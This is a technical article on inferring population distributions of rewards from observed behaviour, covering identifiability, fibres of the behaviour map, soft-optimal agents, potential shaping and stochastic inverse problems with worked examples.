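# Inferring a distribution of rewards from a distribution of behaviour: why many answers fit and how the prior chooses among them

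## What does it mean to infer a distribution of rewards from a distribution of choices?

The actions of people, animals and machines depend on what they value, so an observer who sees only the actions can try to infer the values. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all do this, usually for one decision-maker at a time. For a whole population, the observer starts from a distribution of behaviour (how often each choice occurs across many people) and tries to infer a distribution of rewards (how the values behind those choices vary from person to person). But behaviour often has fewer dimensions than the values that produce it, so many different distributions of rewards would lead to exactly the same choices.

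A small example shows the difficulty. Each person in a large population puts a money value on two goods, θ1 on good 1 and θ2 on good 2, where zero means the person is indifferent between having the good and having nothing. A researcher makes each person take one of the two goods, adds a sum of money to good 2, and varies the sum until the person switches. (For people who initially prefer good 2, the researcher adds the money to good 1 instead.) The person switches when the sum reaches θ1 − θ2, so the researcher learns only the difference between the two values, y = θ1 − θ2. Across the population, y is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. The researcher wants to know what share of people have θ1 above zero.

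Some related questions are easy to answer. About 84% of people have y above zero, so about 84% take good 1 when neither good comes with money. If the researcher adds 2 units of money to good 2, about 16% still take good 1. But the choices don't directly show the share of people with θ1 above zero, because that is the share who would take good 1 over nothing, and the experiment never offered that choice.

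### The terms, on the example

A person's reward parameters, θ = (θ1, θ2), are the numbers that describe what the person values. Nobody observes them. To get from them to choices, the researcher needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how someone with given rewards acts. In the model above, people always choose the option worth most to them. A common alternative lets people make mistakes, so that better options are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. The behaviour model determines a function Q, called the behaviour map, that takes reward parameters to the behaviour they produce. In the example, Q(θ1, θ2) = θ1 − θ2, which turns two numbers into one.

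A fibre of the map is the set of all reward parameters that produce one given behaviour. The fibre for y = 1 contains (1, 0), (3, 2), (−4, −5) and every other pair whose first entry exceeds its second by 1, so it is a straight line in the plane of possible θ. The fibres for other values of y are parallel lines, and together they fill the plane. A person's y determines which line their θ is on, but not where on that line. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat any source of data about rewards as a function of the true reward, and call the division of all reward functions into fibres the "invariance partition" of that source.

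If θ is drawn from a distribution P, then the behaviour Q(θ) also has a distribution, called the pushforward of P. It gives a set A of behaviours the probability P(Q⁻¹(A)), where Q⁻¹(A) is the set of all θ whose behaviour lies in A. If θ1 and θ2 are independent and normal, with means 1 and 0 and variance ½ each, the pushforward is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. This matches what the researcher saw, so the distribution over θ is consistent. Butler, Jakeman and Wildey (2017), in *A Consistent Bayesian Formulation for Stochastic Inverse Problems Based on Push-forward Measures*, pose the same problem for engineering models, that of finding a distribution over the hidden inputs whose pushforward equals an observed distribution of outputs. They note that more than one such distribution may exist. Roper, Hakula and Butler (2024), in *From Displacements to Distributions*, write that many typically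 exist.

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observations determines it. The share of people with y above zero is identified, but the share with θ1 above zero is not, however many observations one collects, because adding 10 to both values for every person would leave all their switching points unchanged while making almost everyone prefer good 1 to nothing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how two fields infer preferences from choices, treats identification as a question about inverting a function from preferences and beliefs to behaviour. It concludes that, without further restrictions, no unique set of preferences and beliefs can be recovered from the behaviour.

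A prior is a distribution over θ that the researcher chooses before seeing the behaviour. Its pushforward is the predicted distribution of behaviour. If the prior makes θ1 and θ2 independent normals with mean 0 and variance 1, the predicted distribution of y has mean 0 and variance 2. The observed distribution doesn't match that prediction, and the researcher can correct it. The prior also implies how people are distributed along each fibre. No amount of data on y can show that this part is wrong, but the researcher's estimate of θ1 depends on it.

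### Why anyone wants the rewards

If the share with θ1 above zero is so hard to infer, one might settle for describing the choices well, without trying to infer values. Much of machine learning does this by training a system to copy an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the values too, which is harder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy, or from examples of it, and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They meant it for acquiring a skill from someone who has it and for finding out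 what a natural system is optimising.

Inferring rewards is harder than copying behaviour, and the main argument for doing it is that rewards should still apply when circumstances change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a copied policy is tied to the conditions under which the expert acted, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. Rawat and Rust give a good example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate had varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes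 better off, bring in more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Purchase records alone do not measure welfare, so the finding that most Danes would be better off depended on the estimated preferences.

Another reason to infer rewards is that people who train AI systems often cannot write the reward function down. Chess has an obvious one (win, lose or draw), but scrambling an egg does not. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters for routes in Google Maps, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

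An unidentified reward can also do damage in these uses. Two reward functions may produce indistinguishable behaviour but lead to quite different responses to a new policy, as *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out for agents who interact with one another. The ambiguity is harmless, as Skalse and colleagues point out, when every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the application at hand. For example, a planner who will keep making people choose between good 1 and good 2, and will change only the sums of money, needs only the distribution of y. But a planner who intends to withdraw good 2 needs to know about θ1, which these choices don't identify.

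### Three meanings of "reward distribution"

The phrase "reward distribution" has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the running example, the distribution of rewards is the spread of rewards across a population. Each person has a definite θ, but θ differs between people, so the distribution would still exist if someone knew every θ exactly. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observed that most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed a single expert with one fixed reward function, and listed only a few exceptions. One exception, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) by Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf, allows for experts who attempt the same task with different preferences and places a population model over them.

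Companies that build language models now face this question in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, one algorithm fits a reward function to their votes, and another trains the model to score well on it. The people disagree, and the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists whose preferences the fitted reward represents as one of four basic statistical questions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models the population explicitly. Person i has parameters θᵢ drawn from an unknown population distribution, and the probability that this person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

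Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, work with something very close to the running example. They give each answer a normally distributed reward, with a mean r and a standard deviation s, so that the model can represent disagreement among annotators. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Add a constant to every r and no probability changes. Multiply every r and every s by the same positive number and, again, no probability changes. So comparisons lose both the level of the rewards and their scale. The researcher with her sums of money does better than this, because she learns the size of each person's difference, where a vote records only its sign. It is also worth noticing that the formula would look the same if the spread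 lay within each annotator and not between them. Fang and colleagues use it for disagreement, but that is an interpretation, and votes pooled over annotators do not establish it.

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a "reward distribution" describes an observer's uncertainty about one agent's single reward function. The observer starts with a prior over candidate reward functions, multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate, and rescales the results to get the posterior. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced the method in 2007, with a behaviour model in which an action is more likely the more it is worth. Suppose that one person in the running example, Anna, has a y of exactly 1. The observer's posterior for Anna lies entirely on the line θ1 − θ2 = 1, and the prior determines how it spreads along that line, but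 her actual reward is a single point on it. If the posterior gives a 70% chance that her θ1 is positive, that figure describes the observer's uncertainty about Anna, not the share of people with a positive θ1. Inferring one person's reward and inferring the distribution of rewards in a population do involve the same map and fibres, which is why Bayesian methods are so often used in work on populations.

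The third meaning is randomness in the reward itself. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) treats the reward for a given action in a given situation as a random quantity. For example, a robot that handles a fragile object may get different results from the same movement, and the dopamine signals that drive animal behaviour vary from trial to trial. Under the usual behaviour models, an expert who maximises expected reward responds only to the average, so demonstrations carry no information about this variation, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. To infer more than the average, Wu and colleagues consider agents that are sensitive to risk. This problem is separate from inferring how rewards vary between people, and a researcher interested in that question can set it aside.

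### Many values of θ, or one value behind noise

Statistics courses mostly teach a problem that superficially resembles this one. There is one true θ, and each reading equals Q(θ) plus a measurement error. With more readings, the errors average out and the estimate of θ becomes more precise. In *Parameter Estimation with Maximal Updated Densities*, Pilosov, del-Castillo-Negrete and colleagues (2022) call this a parameter identification problem. They reserve the term "stochastic inverse problem" for the case where θ itself varies and the goal is to find its distribution.

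Roper and colleagues study a physical case of the second kind, the rotating drum screens that sort minerals and solid waste. Each screen has three sections, whose stiffnesses must be inferred from measurements of how the screen deforms. An engineer with one screen and a noisy sensor can estimate these three values more accurately by using a better sensor. But an engineer responsible for a population of screens wants to know how stiffness varies among them, and better sensors won't remove that variation.

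The same data can support either reading. Suppose the researcher in the running example has 10,000 values of y with mean 1 and variance 1. If they are repeated noisy measurements of Anna, the variance comes from measurement noise, and the researcher can infer that Anna's true difference is within about 0.02 of 1. If they are exact measurements of 10,000 people, the variance comes from real differences between people, and measuring another 10,000 people would give about the same variance.

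Pilosov and colleagues worked through an example that shows the contrast clearly because non-uniqueness plays no role. Their θ lies between −1 and 1, and Q(θ) = θ⁵, which is one-to-one, so every fibre is a single point. They began with a uniform distribution over θ, generated noisy readings around a true output of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and solved both problems with 5, 10 and 20 readings. With more readings, the posterior for a single fixed θ became increasingly peaked near the fifth root of 0.25, about 0.76, while the distribution for a varying θ stabilised and kept its width.

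They also took the posterior from a single reading of 0.25 and pushed it forward through Q. The result had two peaks and did not match the observed distribution. The extra peak arises because a wide range of θ has a fifth power close to zero, so a uniform prior puts a lot of probability on predicted behaviour near zero, and one noisy reading does not remove it. Butler and colleagues had found the same mismatch with the same map. Neither group considers it a fault in Bayesian inference, which is not meant to reproduce the observed distribution when the problem is to estimate one fixed θ. Butler and colleagues prefer the ordinary Bayesian method when the prior comes from a more reliable process than the measurements do. But a posterior for one fixed θ does not tell a researcher how rewards are distributed in a population.

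Actual choice data tend to mix the two. A person asked the same question twice may give different answers, so part of the spread in y could come from inconsistency within people and the rest from differences between them. With one answer per person, a variance of 1 is compatible with any split, so the researcher needs repeated answers or an assumption about the noise. The running example makes every measurement exact, so the fibres are the only obstacle. They are an obstacle in both problems. For example, 10,000 noisy readings of Anna place her very close to the line θ1 − θ2 = 1 but leave her position along it exactly as uncertain as before.

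## Why does an agent's behaviour not fix its reward function?

Anna's choices between two goods did not fully determine her rewards. The same is true of an agent that acts in many situations over a long time, where each action affects what the agent can do next. Even if a researcher knows exactly how the agent acts in every situation, one number per situation remains free in its reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the optimal way of controlling a system reveals the costs that the controller is minimising.

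### Counting the missing numbers

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s' after that action. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Here the reward parameters θ are the entries of the table r, and the behaviour map takes this table to a policy.

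Suppose the researcher knows everything except r. This is fairly plausible, because the researcher can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities from observed frequencies. Cao and colleagues point out that if the agent keeps returning to a state s, the share of visits on which it takes action a converges to π(a|s).

The reward table has |S||A| entries. In each state the action probabilities must sum to one, so the policy contains only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, which is |S| fewer. With ten states and four actions, for example, the researcher has to infer 40 rewards from 30 independent probabilities.

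A count like this is only a guide, since it assumes that each number in the policy determines one number in the reward. That assumption fails badly for an agent that always takes the best action, because its policy usually doesn't change when the rewards change a little. The count is exactly right, however, for a soft-optimal agent.

### The fibre of a soft-optimal agent

A soft-optimal agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)). Here H is the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action in state s and largest if it takes all actions equally often. The noise level is λ > 0, and a larger λ makes the agent more random.

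Let V(s) be the most that the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards, including the bonuses for randomness. Let W(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] be the value of taking action a now and acting soft-optimally afterwards. Maximising the objective then gives

π(a|s) = exp(W(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(W(s,b)/λ) and V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(W(s,b)/λ).

By the second equation, the denominator in the first is exp(V(s)/λ), so π(a|s) = exp((W(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and substituting the definition of W gives

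r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Every reward that leads to the policy π therefore has this form for some V. Conversely, if we choose any function V of the state and define r by the last formula, then r leads to π. With this r, r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s). Putting this into the equation for V(s) returns V(s), because the probabilities sum to one. So V satisfies the equation that the agent's true value function must satisfy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this equation has only one solution, so V is the value function for r, and π is the soft-optimal policy.

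Cao and colleagues state this as a theorem for policies that give every action some probability. The fibre of π has |S| dimensions, one for each value V(s), which matches the count. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result from finite tables to general spaces of states and actions.

The agent weighs an action's immediate reward plus the value of what it leads to later. The policy shows only how these sums compare, not how much of each comes from the present and how much from the future. Setting the value function V to 0 everywhere puts all of it in the present and gives r = λ log π, which van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) call a pseudo-reward in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Cao and colleagues observe that many algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning tacitly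 make a similar choice, and so treat the agent as short-sighted. Such a reward would explain a chess player's queen sacrifice as a preference for losing the queen, even if the player made it to win three moves later.

### Two rewards for one policy

The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying keeps the agent where it is, and switching moves it to the other state. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that the agent takes each action half the time in both states. Since log ½ is about −0.693, the formula gives these rewards for two choices of V:

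| State and action | Reward if V = (0, 0) | Reward if V = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| State 1, switch | −0.693 | 9.307 |
| State 2, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| State 2, switch | −0.693 | −9.693 |

With the first reward, the agent has no reason to prefer either action, so it acts at random. With the second, the actions give different immediate rewards, but differences in future reward cancel these out. In state 1, switching gives 9 more immediate reward than staying, but it moves the agent from a state worth 10 to one worth 0, a loss of 9 after discounting. In state 2, switching gives 9 less immediate reward than staying, but moving to state 1 is worth 9 after discounting. Both rewards therefore produce the same uniform policy, and no amount of observation in this environment can distinguish them.

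Suppose the switch in state 1 breaks, so that pressing it leaves the agent in state 1, and the agent knows this. With the first reward, the agent remains indifferent. With the second, both actions in state 1 now lead to the same place, so only the difference of 9 in immediate reward matters, and the agent presses "switch" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁹), or 99.99% of the time. The agent can now collect 9.307 at every step in state 1, so in state 2 it switches 99.97% of the time instead of half the time.

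Other behaviours are possible too. For general V, the immediate advantage of pressing "switch" in state 1 is 0.9(V(1) − V(2)), which can be any number. So for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reward in the fibre leads the agent to press the broken switch with that probability. For example, with V = (−10, 0), the agent would almost never press it.

Adding the same constant to both entries of V is harmless because it only adds a constant to all four rewards. The ambiguity that matters is in the difference V(1) − V(2), and in general in |S| − 1 such differences. Cao and colleagues show that a second policy of the same agent, under a different discount factor or sufficiently different transitions, can determine these differences.

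### Potential shaping and its counterpart in economics

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the same freedom in 1999 while working on a different problem. A programmer who trains an agent often wants to add small rewards for progress, so that the agent learns faster, without changing which policy is best. They showed that it is always safe to add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential. This method, called potential shaping, works because the additions cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s') on entering a state and loses the same amount, after discounting, at the next step. Over an infinite future, only −Φ of the starting state is left, which is the same whatever the agent does.

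In the two-state example, the second reward is the first one shaped with Φ = −V. An agent that starts in state 1 collects 10 more in total discounted reward under the second reward than under the first, whatever it does. If it stays for ever, it collects an extra 1 per step, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it switches at once and remains in state 2, it collects the extra 10 immediately.

Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, provided the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The table r(s,a) in the switch example has no place for the next state, so the formula averages the shaping term over the transitions from before the switch broke and assigns the result to pressing the switch. Once the switch is broken, pressing it leaves the agent in state 1, so the agent should receive the same shaping term as for staying. Instead, it still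 receives the term for a move it no longer makes.

Letting the reward depend on the next state would solve this problem, but the behaviour would then determine even less of the reward function. A table r(s,a,s') for the example has eight entries, while the policy still contains only two independent numbers. Some entries describe transitions that never happened, such as pressing "switch" in state 1 and remaining there, so the researcher can give them any value. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that one can freely choose the expected reward in a new environment for every state and action whose transitions have changed, and still find a reward function that explains the old behaviour perfectly.

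Economists also derived the fibre, using a different model. In John Rust's 1987 model of dynamic choice, people always take the best action rather than randomising, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the person sees and the researcher doesn't. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail), the researcher sees exactly the choice probabilities of a soft-optimal agent. Kang proves that, with matching scales, the two models give the same distribution of states and actions. So a record of states and actions can't show whether an agent likes variety or reacts to circumstances the observer can't see. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already shown in 2002, in the economists' version, that rewards with the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential.

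Economists usually respond by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the fixed action was replacing the engine. This picks out a single reward from each fibre. Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is right for observed behaviour, since every policy is consistent with the choice, but the choice does affect predictions. Setting the reward for "stay" to zero in both states of the example forces all four rewards to be zero, which implies that the agent will be indifferent when the switch breaks. If the second reward is the true one, that prediction is badly wrong. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the subject to choose the fixed action; opting out, for instance, may plausibly have an immediate reward of zero.

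We could instead assume that rewards depend only on the state. In the example, this forces V(1) = V(2), leaving only a constant undetermined. But this assumption rules out any agent that cares which button it presses, and in other environments it may leave more than a constant undetermined.

### How the fibre changes with the behaviour model

An agent that makes no mistakes reveals less than a soft-optimal one. Suppose that the agent always switches in state 1 and always stays in state 2, and that each of these actions is strictly the best one available. Skalse and colleagues show that one can build a reward that fits this policy by again choosing any V and then subtracting any positive penalty from the reward of each action the agent avoids. Two values of V and two penalties are free, so the fibre has four dimensions, as many as the reward table itself. The policy excludes the many tables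 that make some other action best, but it doesn't fix any entry in the table. There are four such policies, and they divide nearly the whole four-dimensional space of rewards into four large regions.

If an optimal agent may ignore some of its equally good actions, a reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time.

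The noisy behaviour model that Ramachandran and Amir used, now called Boltzmann rationality, resembles soft optimality, except that the agent ignores its own future randomness when it values each action. Skalse and colleagues find that the two models divide the reward functions into the same fibres. But the same observed policy can correspond to different fibres under the two models, because only a soft-optimal agent gets a bonus in states where it can act randomly without losing much reward.

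Comparisons of trajectories are another source of data. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. Suppose a person compares two trajectories and prefers the second with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(G2 − G1))), where G1 and G2 are their discounted sums of rewards and β is a known number that measures how reliable the person is. What we can learn about the reward depends on which trajectories the person compares. If every trajectory begins in state 1, the second reward in the example makes every sum 10 higher than the first reward does, so the comparisons can't distinguish the two rewards. But if the person compares staying for ever in state 1 with staying for ever in state 2, and β = 1, they prefer state 1 with probability 50% under the first reward and 99.995% under the second.

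Comparisons of fragments reveal even more if they include the empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. The person can then compare a single step with no step, and if they prefer the step with probability p, its reward is log(p/(1 − p))/β. The researcher in the running example never offered this choice, between good 1 and nothing.

Applied to the two-state example, with rewards that depend on state and action, the theorems of Skalse and colleagues give the following counts.

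| What the researcher knows exactly | Free numbers, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal agent with one best action in each state | 4 |
| The policy of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent | 2 |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories that all start in state 1 | 2 |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories that start in either state | 1 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, including the empty one | 0 |

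A person's mistakes in comparing two fragments can help us infer how far apart their rewards are, if mistakes are more common when the rewards are close. Without mistakes, we learn only which fragment is better, so doubling every reward would change none of the answers. But the extra information comes from the assumed formula for the errors as much as from the data. Skalse and colleagues warn that it relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise would not provide it.

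### Unknown noise, discounting and beliefs

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, but nobody knows this for people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how human preferences relate to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Learning the reward and the behaviour model together from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve it either. Even a researcher who has the right kind of model may not know the values of its parameters.

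The noise level is the mildest case. As with the annotators' votes, rescaling the rewards and the noise together changes nothing, so van der Laan and colleagues simply set λ to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. This is harmless until the researcher needs to compare the rewards with something in other units, such as money. Take an agent that switches 80% of the time in state 1, and offer it a single payment of 1 for staying this once. If λ = 1 in units of money, the chance that it switches falls to about 60%. If λ = 10, the chance falls only to 78%, because the same behaviour now reflects stronger preferences and more noise. (For the uniform policy the noise level happens not to matter, since log π is the same for every action and changing λ only adds a constant to the rewards.)

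An unknown discount factor enlarges the set of rewards that fit the uniform policy. An impatient agent with γ = 0.5 and V = (18, 0) also takes each action half the time if its rewards in state 1 are 8.307 for staying and 17.307 for switching, and its rewards in state 2 are the same as in the second reward above. Staying in state 1 for a step earns the patient agent 1 more than staying in state 2, and it earns the impatient agent 9 more. If γ can take any value, three of the four numbers in the table are free instead of two. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known because learning it from choices takes further assumptions or other information. Econometricians have tried to learn more from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe their aim as inferring the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs together.

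People may not even discount by a constant factor per step. Experiments suggest that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, and this can make them change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home, worth 0. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and going home is better. Someone who doesn't foresee this buys the membership and never uses it. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor and optimal choices would have to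 conclude that the person likes buying memberships, or likes going home with one.

The problem is provably general. If two discount functions give the next step different weights relative to the present, then in nearly every environment with episodes of bounded length, every reward has a partner that produces the same behaviour under the first function and different behaviour under the second. So even a researcher who correctly models someone as a hyperbolic discounter can't tell from behaviour alone what that person would do with more consistent preferences.

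The expectation E[V(s')] in the formula depends on the agent's beliefs, because an agent acts on the transitions it expects, even if it is wrong. Suppose the agent in the two-state example thinks the switch in state 1 works with probability p. With γ = 0.9 and V = (10, 0), the reward for pressing it is 0.307 + 9p, which ranges from 0.307 to 9.307 as p goes from 0 to 1. The same behaviour may therefore occur because the agent enjoys pressing the switch or because it doubts that anything will happen.

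*Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies the same ambiguity in simple physical tasks, such as throwing a bean bag at a target. A person who keeps throwing short may expect targets to be close, or may think overshooting is worse than undershooting. In 100 simulated data sets, fixing either the expected distance or the cost of overshooting at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate. When the researchers fitted real data from one participant in a task that involved producing a given force, different cost functions led to very different conclusions about what the participant had expected.

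If the researcher in the two-state example knows neither γ nor p, the uniform policy no longer determines any of the four rewards or any relation between them. It still rules out some reward tables, such as any in which both states give a higher reward for switching than for staying.

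## Which reward distributions fit the same distribution of behaviour?

A researcher who studies a whole population has to ask which distributions of rewards would produce exactly the distribution of behaviour that she observed. This is the stochastic inverse problem. If P_obs is the observed distribution of behaviour, a distribution P over the reward parameters θ is a solution when

P(Q⁻¹(B)) = P_obs(B) for every set B of behaviours.

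Butler, Jakeman and Wildey (2018), in *Convergence of Probability Densities using Approximate Models for Forward and Inverse Problems*, call such a consistent P a pullback. They compare the inverse problem of finding a pullback with the forward problem of computing the pushforward from a known P. The forward problem has exactly one answer, while the inverse problem may have none, one or infinitely many.

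A version of the running example with only four types of people shows why. Suppose each good is worth either 0 or 1 to each person, so y = θ1 − θ2 is −1, 0 or 1, and the researcher finds the following shares.

| Observed y | Share of people | Types (θ1, θ2) on the fibre |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20% | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 50% | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| 1 | 30% | (1, 0) |

The data determine the shares of types (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the combined share of the other two types, but not how that combined share divides between them. Let s be the fraction of this middle group that values both goods at 1. Every s from 0 to 1 fits the data. The share of people with θ1 = 1 is 0.3 + 0.5s, which lies between 30% and 80% because the range of values is limited.

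### When a solution exists

A solution exists only if the behaviour model can produce what people did. None of the four types can have y = 2, so if some people switched at 2, no mixture of the types would fit. A soft-optimal agent takes every action with some probability, so no distribution of finite rewards can explain people who never take a certain action. Li, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Problems Over Probability Measure Space*, state the general rule that no solution exists when P_obs gives some probability to outputs outside the range of the map.

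If the range does contain every observed behaviour, we can construct a solution by choosing one θ from each fibre and assigning it to everyone who shows that behaviour. The choice need only be regular enough for the result to have well-defined probabilities, and the tutorial *Measures and all that* (2014) proves that such a choice is possible under standard conditions. Even then, there may be no solution with a density. If 10% of people in the original running example switched at precisely 1, for instance, no density over the plane could fit, because the line θ1 − θ2 = 1 has no area. Butler and colleagues (2017) therefore required P_obs to give zero probability to any set of behaviours whose fibres have zero total volume.

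When no reward distribution fits the behaviour exactly, a researcher can look for the closest fit, but the answer depends on how she measures closeness. Suppose the shares at −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%, and 2 is impossible under the behaviour model. Li and colleagues show that a large family of measures, the φ-divergences, leads to dropping the impossible behaviour and scaling up the rest, which gives 22%, 56% and 22% at −1, 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, leads to moving the probability of each impossible behaviour to the nearest possible one, which gives 20%, 50% and 30%. The misfit is a sign that the measurements are noisy or the behaviour model is wrong.

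### Splitting a distribution along the fibres

With four types, we can divide each group by hand. When y is continuous, each exact value has probability zero, so the usual formula for a conditional probability divides zero by zero. The disintegration theorem still lets us split any distribution over θ into a distribution over behaviours and, for each behaviour, a distribution over its fibre. We can therefore draw a person from P by first drawing a behaviour and then drawing a point on its fibre.

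In symbols, let P be a distribution over θ and let P_Q be its pushforward. There is a family of distributions P_y, one for each behaviour y, such that P_y(Q⁻¹(y)) = 1 and

P(A) = ∫ P_y(A) dP_Q(y) for every set A of reward parameters.

*Ratner's Theorems on Unipotent Flows* gives the conditions. Both spaces must be complete separable metric spaces, such as ordinary finite-dimensional space, and Q must be a Borel map, such as any continuous function. The family P_y is then unique, except possibly on a set of behaviours with probability zero.

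This theorem lets us describe every solution. Suppose first that P is a solution. Its pushforward is then P_obs, so

P(A) = ∫ P_y(A) dP_obs(y).

Any two solutions therefore agree on how many people are on each fibre, and they can differ only in the conditional distributions P_y.

Now suppose we choose the P_y ourselves and define P by the same formula. Each P_y can be any distribution on the fibre of y, as long as the P_y vary with y regularly enough for the integral to make sense. For any set B of behaviours, P_y(Q⁻¹(B)) is 1 if y is in B, because the whole fibre of y then lies inside Q⁻¹(B), and 0 otherwise. The integral therefore equals P_obs(B), so P is a solution.

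So the data determine the distribution over fibres but do not constrain the conditional distribution on each fibre. *A Distributions-Based Approach to Data-Consistent Inversion* (Bergstrom, Butler and Wildey, 2024) illustrates this with metal rods that differ in length and in diffusivity, which is how quickly heat spreads through them. One temperature reading narrows a rod's length and diffusivity to a curve of possible pairs. Readings from many rods determine the probability of each band of curves, but not how that probability is spread within the band.

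Every solution gives the same probability to a set of reward parameters made up of whole fibres, such as the set where θ1 − θ2 exceeds 2, so the data determine that probability. The set where θ1 exceeds zero cuts through every fibre, so its probability also depends on the P_y. Butler, Estep and colleagues (2014), in *Solving Stochastic Inverse Problems using Sigma-Algebras on Contour Maps*, prove that the solution is unique on unions of whole fibres, which they call contour events. For any other set, they need an assumption about the distribution along each fibre, and they say that observations cannot supply it.

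### One solution or infinitely many

If two reward distributions fit the data, so does any mixture of them. Suppose P and P′ both produce the observed distribution of behaviour, P_obs. If a fraction t of a population has rewards drawn from P and the rest have rewards drawn from P′, the probability of a set B of behaviours is t·P_obs(B) + (1 − t)·P_obs(B), which equals P_obs(B). The solutions therefore form a convex set, and a problem with two different solutions has infinitely many.

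Some solutions are not mixtures of any others. *A characterization for solutions of the Monge-Kantorovich mass transport problem* (2014) shows that, under suitable conditions, these are exactly the ones that give everyone with the same behaviour the same θ. The example with four types has two such solutions, s = 0 and s = 1. The original running example has infinitely many, such as θ = (y, 0), where nobody cares about good 2, and θ = (y/2, −y/2). A theorem by Li and colleagues yields this last solution if we minimise the average of θ1² + θ2². Here, this preference for small numbers implies that two people who switch at the same sum have identical values for both goods.

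The solution is unique exactly when almost every observed fibre is a single point, meaning that the behaviours with larger fibres have a total probability of zero. P_y must then put all its probability on that point. Otherwise, a set of behaviours with positive probability has fibres with at least two points each, and we can get different solutions by putting P_y on different points in those fibres.

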